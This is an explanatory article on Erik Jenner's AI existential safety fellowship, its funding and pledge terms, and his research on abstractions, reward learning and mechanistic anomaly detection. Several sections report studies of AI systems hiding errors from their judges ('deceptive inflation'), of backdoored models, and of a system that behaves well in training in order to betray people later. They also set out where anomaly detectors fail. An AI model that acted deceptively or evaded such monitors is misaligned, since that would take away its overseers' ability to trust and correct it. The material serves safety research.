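# Erik Jenner's Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship and the Alignment Research It Supported

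## The 2022 award and the terms of the fellowship

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety funds doctoral research on how artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and on how to prevent one. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, pays for the fellowship and chose its first eight PhD fellows in 2022. One of them was Erik Jenner, who was about to start a computer science PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. A second funder, Open Philanthropy, agreed to pay half. Jenner's research at Berkeley included the mathematics of abstraction and the internal workings of a chess-playing program. In February 2025 he joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

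### The institute and its donor

The Future of Life Institute says it works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies, namely AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, funded the fellowships. The developers of Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency, had given him some of their tokens. According to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022), he used part of that gift to support PhD students in AI. Buterin credited the Shiba Inu community with having "made these fellowships possible" in a July 2022 post that appears in International Business Times' *SHIB's Kusama Reacts After Buterin Praises Shiba Inu For Making 'Fellowships Possible'*. The fellowships were the first part of a $25 million, multi-year FLI grants programme on existential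 risk.

### Jenner's starting point

Jenner earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Heidelberg in 2020, and in the spring of 2022 he was finishing a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam. He had already worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group that Russell founded and where Jenner would do his PhD. Russell is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities use it, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

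Much of CHAI's work concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Most current AI uses neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A training procedure adjusts a network's numerical settings until its outputs are good. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it turns an input into an output. Nobody designs these numbers by hand or labels them, so researchers in a field called interpretability study networks' internals to explain how they produce their outputs.

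A reward function scores what an AI system does, so that training can push the system towards behaviour with a high score. Nobody knows how to write down such a function for most of what people care about, so researchers try to have a program learn it from examples of human behaviour or from human judgements about which of two outcomes is better. This is called reward learning, and the learned function is called a reward model. In his earlier work with CHAI, Jenner had studied the mathematical structure of reward functions and how to interpret reward models. The publication list on FAR.AI's *Erik Jenner* page also includes "imitation", a software package dated September 2022 that implements seven algorithms for learning behaviour or rewards from people.

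### Selection

FLI launched the programme in the autumn of 2021, with a deadline of 29 October for PhD applicants (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*). Almost 100 people from 18 countries applied (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*). An external panel of 25 academics picked eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow, or about one applicant in eleven. The rate for PhD applicants alone could be higher or lower, since FLI counted the PhD and postdoctoral applications together.

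Will Jones (2022) announced the results in the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*. Four of the eight PhD fellows were at Berkeley: Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Alexander Pan and Erik Jones. The other four were at Cambridge, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute. Nisan Stiennon, the postdoctoral fellow, was also at Berkeley, at CHAI, so five of the nine fellows in the first class worked there.

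FLI gave Jenner's topic as "developing principled techniques for aligning even very powerful AI systems with human values", which is an aim more than a plan. Some of the other fellows' topics specified a technique or a type of system (Usman Anwar's included "inverse constrained reinforcement learning"), while Jenner's specified only the goal and the hard case, systems much more powerful than those of 2022. The biography on the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* page similarly describes him as interested in alignment techniques that "could scale to very powerful future AI systems". Neither description committed him to the subjects he went on to study.

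### What the fellowship paid for

The 2022 fellowship was open to students starting a PhD that year who planned to work on AI existential safety, and to existing PhD students who had no other funding for such work. It offered five years of support, with a possible extension. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, FLI would cover tuition, fees and the stipend of the student's PhD programme up to $40,000 a year. Elsewhere, it would adjust the stipend to local conditions. Fellows would also receive a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing, and invitations to workshops with other researchers in the field.

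The $10,000 was probably an annual sum, though FLI did not say so explicitly. In 2022 FLI wrote that "annual funding" would cover tuition, fees and stipend "as well as a fund of $10,000". Read literally, that means $10,000 every year, or $50,000 over the five years. FLI's current page, *Technical PhD Fellowships*, applies the word "annual" to the stipend but not to the fund, which looks more like a single payment. The difference may be a matter of layout, because Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, a notice for the same round as the current page, still has the 2022 wording.

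### What counted as eligible research

Fellows had to work on what FLI calls AI existential safety research. FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's potential, with human extinction as the obvious example. Fellows could either analyse the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and ask which research would reduce the risk, or do technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. FLI used this two-part definition when it first invited applications in 2021, and again in the call for the 2023 class that Cynthia Chen and Zhijing Jin, two of the 2022 fellows, posted online.

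On its current page, FLI adds examples, several with conditions. Interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps analyse whether a system's future behaviour, perhaps in situations unlike those it has met so far, could cause an existential catastrophe. New mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI count to the extent that the analysis is relevant to predicting or preventing such catastrophes. FLI sets no such condition on work to give AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, or on research to protect advanced AI from cyberattack.

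FLI considers some research valuable but outside the fellowship's scope, such as preventing collisions between self-driving cars or making AI systems more competent in general. Such work can still qualify if the researcher pursues it as part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

The definition depends much more on the purpose of the research than on its method. An explanation of how a network plays chess would not meet the interpretability condition just by being correct. Someone would also have to argue that the same methods could help predict what a dangerous system will do. That argument can be reasonable, but it concerns future use, so a funder has to judge it years before anyone can check it.

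### The split with Open Philanthropy

Jenner also held an AI fellowship from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In April 2022 it named him as one of eleven PhD students in that year's class, for whom it recommended a total of about $1.84 million over five years. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page lists five of the eleven as also holding Buterin Fellowships: Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar, Chen and Jin. Open Philanthropy and FLI split the funding equally for those five.

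Open Philanthropy calls the five "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows", almost certainly by mistake. Its biographies describe all five as current or incoming PhD students, FLI lists them as PhD fellows, and Stiennon, the one person who won the postdoctoral award, is not in Open Philanthropy's class.

Because the funders split the costs equally, FLI's share of Jenner's stipend was at most $100,000, half of $40,000 a year for five years, before tuition and fees. If they split the research fund the same way, it would add at most $25,000 to FLI's share if it was annual, or $5,000 if it was a single payment. No source found gives the amount that either funder actually paid. Open Philanthropy's average of about $167,000 per student, which is $1.84 million divided by eleven, is a poor guide to Jenner's case. Open Philanthropy shared the costs of some students in the class but not others, one student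 was already in the fifth year of a PhD, and the total was an estimate because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain.

The funders' requirements also differed somewhat. FLI defined which research was eligible, while Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy said it chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Its mandate gave Jenner a lot of freedom, since his stated topic was so open.

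### Jenner's move to Google DeepMind

Jenner spent less than five years at Berkeley, joining Google DeepMind in February 2025 as a research scientist on its AGI Safety and Alignment team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The date comes from the *Erik Jenner* page of MATS, a programme in which experienced AI safety researchers, including Jenner, mentor newer ones. At DeepMind, he works mainly on AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals turn out to be bad.

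If the PhD began in the autumn of 2022, as is usual in the United States, the move came about two and a half years in, halfway through the fellowship's maximum term. MATS describes him as "previously" a PhD student at CHAI, so he may have graduated early or left without the degree. No record of a completed doctorate was found. If the stipend stopped when the job began, the maximum amounts above fall by half, to about $100,000 in total and $50,000 from FLI.

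### The later pay pledge

FLI has since changed the terms for new fellows. It now runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, and new fellows must pledge to donate part of their pay if they take certain jobs within two years of completing the fellowship. The pledge covers jobs at companies that are racing to build AGI or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding AI regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A fellow who takes such a job must give half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and FLI find acceptable. The pledge sets no end date for the donations.

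This pledge is not part of the terms that FLI announced in 2022, and there is no evidence that it ever applied to Jenner.

It is harder to establish when FLI added the pledge. Chen and Jin's call for the 2023 class has the same financial terms as the year before and no pledge. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, a call with a deadline in November 2023, does not quote one either. The pledge is on FLI's page for the round that closed in November 2025. It also names xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023, so at least that wording cannot date from the first class. FLI therefore most likely added the pledge between late 2023 and late 2025. However, this is inferred from the pledge's absence from the earlier calls, and people who repost a call do leave things out. Oregon State's notice for the 2025 deadline omits the pledge, even though FLI's own page for that round includes it.

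FLI says it requires the pledge because it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". It asks fellows to confirm they know that it considers moving from the fellowship to such a company, "even on a safety team", to be "a net negative for humanity", but they don't have to say they agree. FLI applies the same pledge to its technical postdoctoral fellows, according to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* carry the same stipend and research fund but have no such condition, so its concern seems to be specifically with technical researchers.

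FLI does not argue for the assessment on the fellowship page. Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* shows some of the thinking behind it. Tegmark, FLI's president, divides people who work on AI safety into two camps and describes one as wanting to race to superintelligence "safely". On that view, a safety team is part of the race regardless of what its members intend.

Rohin Shah, who heads the Google DeepMind team that Jenner joined, holds nearly the opposite view. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe at a technical level. He argued that a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety can disrupt several of the others in ways nobody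 predicted. Somebody who knows the whole process therefore has to get each idea into the product, and Shah said this now holds his team back more than a lack of ideas does.

Shah has an obvious interest in the question, and he is in the financial position that FLI worries about. Still, his argument is specific, and FLI does not answer it on its page. It does not settle the matter, because Shah is talking about how safe a company's models are, and FLI about whether the world is better off when capable people join that company. Someone could accept everything he says about Gemini and still think that a safety team helps make a reckless race look respectable. Much depends on how dangerous the race is. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and someone who agrees with him will put more weight on steady improvements from inside. But when asked which outside research had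 been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah picked the work on AI control by Redwood Research, an independent organisation, which suggests that researchers can influence these companies without working for them.

### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may change or drop the pledge, since it is reconsidering the whole programme. It is not taking applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026. On its *Fellowships* page, FLI praises past fellows' work and describes the break as a time to "reassess its direction for the future". It gives no more specific reason and no date for reopening.

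## Theory of abstraction and reward, 2022 to 2024

Early in the PhD, Jenner tried to work out what it means to simplify a computation. An abstraction of a computation is a simpler computation that follows it step by step but leaves out detail. In February 2023, Jenner proposed a mathematical framework for such abstractions in a blog post, *Research agenda*. He had been thinking about the topic for only a few months, and the post has no theorems or experiments.

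The framework is mainly a response to the size of neural networks. Any system that does well on complicated tasks will probably be too big for a person to understand in full, so anyone who wants to reason about it has to leave out details. Programmers already do this. To understand the Linux kernel, they would start with its main modules and how these interact instead of reading all the code.

Jenner wanted a general way to find such summaries of neural networks, ideally automatically, and to choose the ones useful for a particular purpose, such as detecting deception. If people could read the summaries, the method would automate much of interpretability. But he didn't require them to be readable, because software could use them too, for example in mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons.

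### The consistency condition

Jenner describes a computation as a set of memory states and a function f that carries out one step. An abstraction is a function a that turns each detailed state into a simpler one. It has to come with a simple step g such that, for every state x,

a(f(x)) = g(a(x)).

In other words, running a step and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the simple step.

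Suppose f adds two whole numbers and a keeps only whether a number is odd or even. Given 7 and 5, f produces 12, which a turns into "even". Applying a first turns 7 and 5 into "odd" and "odd", and g, the rule for adding odd and even numbers, then also gives "even". The two routes agree for every pair of whole numbers, so parity is a valid abstraction of addition.

Parity is not a valid abstraction of halving. The numbers 2 and 4 are both even, so g would have to treat them identically, but their halves, 1 and 2, differ in parity. Keeping the last two binary digits of a number is enough to determine the parity of its half, but a program that halves again needs the last three, and so on. For a program that keeps halving (and rounding down), any abstraction that tracks parity and meets the condition exactly has to keep the entire number. Jenner expected this kind of problem and warned that requiring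 perfect consistency might often mean using the full computation as its own "abstraction".

Consistency alone is also too easy to satisfy. The full computation always satisfies it, and so does an abstraction with a single state, which keeps no information. Jenner therefore added that a good abstraction should be as small as possible and should predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about. He admitted that the vagueness of these goals hid much of the difficulty.

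They may not be enough either. One of Jenner's own examples is a "black box" abstraction, which maps every state to the output that the computation will produce. That output doesn't change as the computation runs, so g can leave it unchanged and the condition always holds. The black box is small and predicts the output perfectly, but it contains no information about how the computation works. Jenner had also asked whether there is always a unique smallest abstraction, and soon found that there is. But the result is trivial if the only aim is to predict some feature of the output, because the smallest abstraction is then that feature. He did not consider the result important progress.

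### Why the internals matter

Jenner wanted to match a neural network's internal structure because he guessed that this was the most practical way to get a simpler program that behaves the same across many inputs. He acknowledged that a short program that behaved like the network would be very useful even if it used an entirely different algorithm. A small model trained from scratch might match the network on familiar inputs, but nothing guarantees that it would do so on unfamiliar ones. He had little evidence for his guess beyond intuition and some examples. If the guess is right, the agenda fits FLI's current condition for interpretability research well.

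Jenner also listed three limitations. The framework matches each detailed step to one simple step, but a computer that simulates another computer needs many steps for each one it simulates. The framework does not cover how to present information in a form people can easily think about. It also requires exact agreement, while nearly all useful abstractions are "leaky", meaning they sometimes fail. Rounding to the nearest ten is a leaky abstraction of addition: 14 and 14 both round to 10, which suggests a total of 20, but the actual sum is 28, which rounds to 30.

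A reader thought that leaks should be the central subject, not a later refinement. The reader estimated only a 20% chance that a safety result requiring perfect consistency would be useful, and guessed that it would leave out 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a real network would leak. But he argued that some problems, such as finding abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case, and that solutions there might carry over. He had started on the leaky case and was optimistic. The halving example supports the reader's objection, since an exact abstraction has to keep everything in that case.

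### Testing explanations by swapping activations

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) examines how researchers check a proposed abstraction of a real network. Atticus Geiger and collaborators at Stanford had developed a test based on causal abstraction, a theory of when one cause-and-effect model faithfully simplifies another. Redwood Research had developed another, causal scrubbing. In both tests, an explanation consists of a simple diagram of steps and a claim about which part of the network carries out each step.

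Both tests also rely on running the network on one input and, partway through, replacing some activations with those it computed on a different input.

An imaginary network receives two numbers and outputs whether their sum is even. In the proposed explanation, one part computes the parity of the first number, another computes that of the second, and a final part checks whether they match. Given 7 and 5, the network outputs "even".

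In Geiger's test, researchers might replace the activations for 7 with those for 4 and make the same change in the explanation. The explanation now predicts "odd", so the network should answer "odd" too. The score is the share of random swaps after which the two outputs agree. Causal scrubbing allows only swaps that leave every value in the explanation unchanged. Researchers could replace 7 with 3, which is also odd, and check that the network still answers "even".

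Because of this restriction, causal scrubbing accepts an explanation that the other methods reject, one in which every step copies everything it receives. This explanation treats every detail as important, so causal scrubbing allows no swap that could expose a mistake, and the explanation passes automatically. Geiger's test compares the explanation's output with the network's, so it rejects an explanation that outputs the numbers 7 and 5 when the network outputs "even". A commenter who used causal scrubbing replied that the restriction wasn't fundamental to the method and that nobody had yet written up an extension.

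Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it tests combinations of activations that Geiger's method can't produce. When one part of a network feeds several later parts, causal scrubbing makes a separate copy of that part for each path, so each path can receive activations from a different input. This copying can make the running time grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Both tests look only at the final output, so they can accept explanations with invented steps that don't affect it. Jenner's own method, locally consistent abstractions, rejects these explanations because it applies the consistency condition at each step. But if a network contains two copies of a mechanism and averages their results, the method will often accept an explanation that includes only one. The method also doesn't let errors build up. Jenner and colleagues imagined a network that simulates a double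 pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and an explanation that does the same calculation at lower precision. The error is small under Jenner's method, but under the other two the explanation eventually counts as completely wrong.

Jenner was not convinced that researchers should accept only explanations that pass every test, because stricter tests make explanations larger and harder to find, and nobody knew how much the extra strictness helped predict behaviour on new inputs. He thought causal abstraction was a promising way to unify the methods, and researchers have since used it to describe causal scrubbing and several other interpretability techniques in common terms.

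### The review of natural abstractions

Jenner's framework leaves open whether different minds would choose the same abstractions. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had argued for years that they mostly would. Jenner wrote most of *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work published a month after Jenner's own agenda.

"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" splits Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims. One is that many cognitive systems, including people and AI models, learn similar abstractions because they need to predict similar things. A mouse fleeing a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. The other is a mathematical claim that natural abstractions depend on information present in many places. Anyone could estimate how fast a gear is turning from any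 small patch of it, but they couldn't work out the velocity of one atom from a distant patch.

If AI systems learn human concepts, researchers should find it easier to interpret the systems and specify what they ought to do. In an especially lucky case, human values would be natural abstractions too.

Wentworth had mostly published proof sketches, and the reviewers turned two of them into formal proofs. Lawrence Chan proved the telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables in which each depends directly only on the one before. Information about the first variable can't grow along the chain or fall below zero, so the amount must level off. The theorem shows that the best prediction of the first variable also converges. Wentworth saw the information that survives as a candidate for a natural abstraction.

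Leon Lang proved the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which applies to systems of many variables with few direct connections. If a handful of numbers captures everything the variables reveal about the system's underlying parameters, then, apart from a small set of exceptions, the system's probability distribution must belong to the exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that includes the bell curve. Wentworth had hoped to link this result to redundant information, but he told the reviewers that his proof of the link was wrong and that the link had an 80% chance of being false.

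Chan and colleagues found large gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis. No theorem showed that different systems learn the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions form a distinct set instead of blending into each other. The telephone theorem describes which information survives over an infinite distance, but most useful abstractions matter only over finite distances. For example, the speed of a gear is irrelevant in another galaxy.

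The definitions also depend on how someone describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line's midpoint, each one's position carries information about the other's. Describing the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them can remove this redundancy. Physicists use both descriptions. The theory also did not cover how a mind encodes information, so two systems could hold the same information in forms that are practically impossible to translate. Jenner had acknowledged a similar gap in his own framework.

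Wentworth accepted much of this in his reply. He had already been working on encoding and finite distances, and conceded that he had overstated one result. But he thought the choice of variables was less of a problem, because physical interactions are local and so favour descriptions that divide the world into nearby patches. Jenner doubted that this would rule out reasonable descriptions such as the centre of mass. Wentworth later wrote that Jenner's instincts about finite distances were perhaps "better than mine", since the work had proved harder than he expected.

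The reviewers and Wentworth disagreed more about method. The reviewers wanted precise claims and more experiments, since Wentworth himself considered the hypothesis mainly empirical. Wentworth replied that formalizing too early can lock in the wrong definitions, and that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks. The criticism also applies partly to Jenner's agenda, which had no experiments, although Jenner was much more tentative about what he had achieved.

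One of the review's authors later still agreed with its criticisms but was unsure that the review had been very useful, partly because researchers were discussing natural abstractions less. Other writers were still linking to the review in December 2025.

None of the three posts mentions FLI in its acknowledgements. A different programme, MATS, supported Lang's participation, according to the review. In his agenda, Jenner thanks Johannes Treutlein, another 2022 Buterin Fellow, for frequent discussions of the research.

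### Two papers on reward

Jenner also returned to reward functions, which he had studied before the PhD. *STARC* (2023), by Joar Skalse, Lucy Farnik, Sumeet Ramesh Motwani, Jenner and others, introduced a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because doubling every score doesn't change which behaviour is best. STARC metrics therefore remove differences that never affect the ranking of behaviours and rescale what remains to a standard size before measuring the distance. The paper proves a limit on how much true reward a system can lose by switching to behaviour that scores at least as well on a learned reward function. Relative to the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour, the loss is at most a constant times the distance between the learned and true reward functions. The paper also proves a lower bound, so a large distance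 means that a correspondingly bad switch exists. The results assume a finite number of situations and actions, and the distance depends on how the environment works. Calculating it also requires the true reward function, so the metrics are most useful for theory and for experiments where researchers choose the true reward.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell and colleagues, again including Jenner, studied a different source of error in reward learning, which arises when the human judges see only part of what the system did. They assumed that the judges form beliefs about the rest and prefer whichever of two attempts they believe is better, with some random error. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the judges. Their estimate of its value equals the true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. So if the behaviour that looks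 best is worse than the best available, it must produce more overestimation than the best behaviour would, less underestimation, or both. The paper calls the first "deceptive inflation", as when a system hides error messages, and the second "overjustification", as when it wastes effort making good work visible. The proof needs no assumption about the system's intentions. If developers know exactly how the judges form their beliefs, they can sometimes recover the true values from the feedback, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In other cases, several different sets of values fit the feedback equally well, and collecting more feedback doesn't help.

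## Mechanistic anomaly detection

Jenner had mentioned mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in his agenda as one use for abstractions, and in 2023 he and several collaborators began working on it directly.

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded to work on the theory of alignment. Christiano set it out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ARC wanted a mathematical account of the "reason" for a model's output, one that would work even for arbitrarily powerful systems. Christiano also encouraged experiments, since they might produce something useful for real networks even if they didn't meet that standard.

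Jenner worked on the experimental side. The work had started by October 2023, when his collaborator Viktor Rehnberg, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, received computing time to develop a MAD benchmark, according to *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), a record from NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation. In April 2024, Jenner published an introduction to the subject. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024), published the same day, listed a dozen projects for other researchers. The three argued that progress would be easier to measure than in interpretability, because researchers can build tests in which they already know which outputs are anomalous, and nobody has to judge whether an explanation makes sense to a person. They also acknowledged that an anomalous mechanism had no accepted definition,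 and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem.

Jenner's software library, *cupbearer*, gives detectors and tasks a common format, so that anyone can run a new detector on the existing tasks or the existing detectors on a new task. The name refers to the servant who tastes a king's wine for poison.

### The diamond in the vault

A MAD task consists of a model, trusted data and untrusted data. Researchers assume that the model behaves normally on the trusted data. A detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. Researchers may have the untrusted inputs while they build the detector, but they don't have labels for them. If they did, they could simply train a classifier.

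ARC's main example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the owner uses its predictions to choose security measures that keep the diamond in view. But a robber could steal the diamond and cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The model would correctly predict a picture of a diamond, so its output would look the same as if there had been no robbery.

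Jenner imagined a very simple network for this job. It first estimates whether the diamond is safe, stolen and hidden by a screen, or stolen in plain view, and then turns the estimate into a picture. Researchers don't know that the network works this way, but they can study it on cases where they are sure that nobody tampered with the camera. In those cases, they find a set of connected parts that is enough to explain the prediction, because the value of each part follows from the values of the parts that feed into it.

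When a robber puts up a screen, a part outside this set affects the picture. The values inside the set no longer follow from each other, and software can detect the mismatch. This only requires identifying which parts usually account for the output. It doesn't require knowing that one part stands for "safe" and another for "screen", or having seen an example of tampering.

ARC argued that this could work even against a robber who swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms. That explanation doesn't cover the theft, when the robber causes an enormous disturbance but has planned it so that the picture doesn't change.

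The more serious use is to detect when an AI system that behaved well during training only so that it could do harm later begins to act. An important part of the reason for its output is then its estimate that it can now succeed, which was never the case on the trusted data. Jenner pointed out that in a sense the reason is the same in both cases, since the system is always pursuing its own goals. The explanation therefore has to be detailed enough to include why a particular output serves those goals.

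It is unclear whether any level of detail in the explanation would be suitable. David Matolcsi argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a broad explanation would count the betrayal as normal, while a narrow one would cause false alarms whenever something harmless but new happened. If a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill and the AI stopped the theft honestly, a detector might still flag the case. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, expected such false alarms to be common. Others there thought only stranger events would cause them. Matolcsi noted that the disagreement was hard to make precise because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

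ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half the steps of a plan to fake the camera pictures might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. Removing half the steps of an honest plan might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. This difference disappears if the robber is also attacking the cameras, because removing half of an honest defence leaves some cameras exposed and their pictures conflict too. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no solution for this case.

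### The simplest detector

Researchers could build detectors from causal scrubbing or other tests of abstractions, but much simpler detectors exist. One of the simplest fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to a network's activations on trusted inputs, then flags new inputs whose activations would be very unlikely under that curve.

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a point is from the average of the trusted data, relative to how much the trusted data vary in that direction. For a point x, the squared distance is

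D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.

Suppose a network has only two activations. On trusted data, they are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 0.04. Dividing each activation's squared deviation from its mean by its variance and adding the two results gives the squared distance. For the point (2, 0), this is 4/1 + 0/0.04 = 4. For (1, 1), it is 1/1 + 1/0.04 = 26.

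The point (1, 1) is closer to the average than (2, 0) in ordinary distance. But the second activation has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a value of 1 is five standard deviations from the average. Under the Gaussian, (1, 1) has a probability density about 60,000 times lower than (2, 0).

This detector does not use information about how the network computes anything. Jenner thought such methods were rather unprincipled for that reason, but expected them to be strong baselines, meaning simple methods that a more sophisticated one should beat.

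### Tests on "quirky" language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, ran some of the most extensive tests. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models were supposed to answer correctly if the name was Alice and follow a faulty rule if it was Bob. In one version of the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The twelve sets of questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

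The detector had to flag when the model followed Bob's rule. Its trusted data contained only easy questions answered as Alice would, while the test questions were hard. This imitates a situation where people can check the answers to easy questions but must rely on the detector for hard ones. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking the answers would not catch every case.

An earlier version of the test was too easy. Every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by checking for that name. EleutherAI had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

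Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen names for each character. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every test name was new to the detector, so unfamiliarity no longer distinguished the Bob-like names from the Alice-like ones. With the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock).

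The best detector worked "offline", analysing all the unlabelled test inputs before scoring them. It combined the Mahalanobis distance with a search for directions in which the test activations varied much more than the trusted ones. EleutherAI credited Jenner with this method, which adapts an existing technique for finding poisoned training data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama, where it would rank a normal input as more suspicious than an anomalous one about a fifth of the time.

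Even these scores may overstate how well detection would work for some uses. Offline detection works best when many anomalous inputs share a mechanism, as they did here, because Bob always uses the same rule. A system that acts against its users only once would leave no such pattern. The relevant detectors for that case are "online" ones, which score each input as it arrives by comparing it only with trusted data. The table gives the highest AUROC that Johnston and colleagues report for any online detector on each task.

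| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Some of the low scores can be explained by the training or the data rather than the detectors. Llama didn't properly learn Bob's behaviour on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. The science data were also unbalanced, with over 99% of the easy statements true and over 99% of the hard ones false. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, and even there the best online detector was only slightly better than guessing.

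EleutherAI found that the results depended heavily on how far apart the two characters' activations were, relative to the overall variation in activations. They were closer together on Llama. A detector that looks for unusual activations has little basis for distinguishing two ways of answering if both produce similar activations, even when the answers differ. EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" and gave MAD a lower priority.

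EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that none of the new methods consistently beat the simpler ones, although more mechanistic detectors should in principle do better. Some of EleutherAI's detectors estimated how much the model's answer would change if each of its components produced its average output instead of its actual one. With the same scoring rule, these averaged 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for detectors that used activations alone, but on Llama they were worse, at 0.730 against 0.762. They did help a lot in particular cases, such as Mistral's sentence task, where the mechanistic version scored 0.957 while the activation version was at chance. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks activations down into separate features, didn't help on Llama either.

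These results weaken the case for the "mechanistic" part of MAD, which rested on the hope that examining how a network reaches its output would reveal things a statistical outlier test would miss. So far this had happened only on some tasks, and there was no way to know in advance which ones.

EleutherAI thanked Jenner for "fruitful discussion, ideas, and code", and its own code is in a modified copy of cupbearer. But Jenner was not an author of the paper. A grant from Open Philanthropy funded two of its three authors, David Johnston and Nora Belrose.

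### Two objections to the programme

Researchers can only measure a detector's accuracy if they know which cases are anomalous, so they usually create the anomalies themselves. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels called it a serious concern for their own programme that such tests might all be poor stand-ins for real cases, and that this might be hard to tell. One anomaly researchers create is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. Further training on trusted data is a reasonable defence against backdoors, since the model may forget the trigger. It makes no sense against a system that behaved well throughout training in order to betray people later, because the trusted data would just be more of the same training.

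They replied that researchers could use many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and look for methods that do well on all of them. They also suggested making the tests harder than reality, for example by trying to defeat the detectors. This plan is sensible, but the EleutherAI detectors failed by its standard. Johnston and colleagues concluded that finding out whether a detector will work in a real case requires a benchmark that closely resembles that case, which is difficult when the case involves a kind of AI system that doesn't exist yet.

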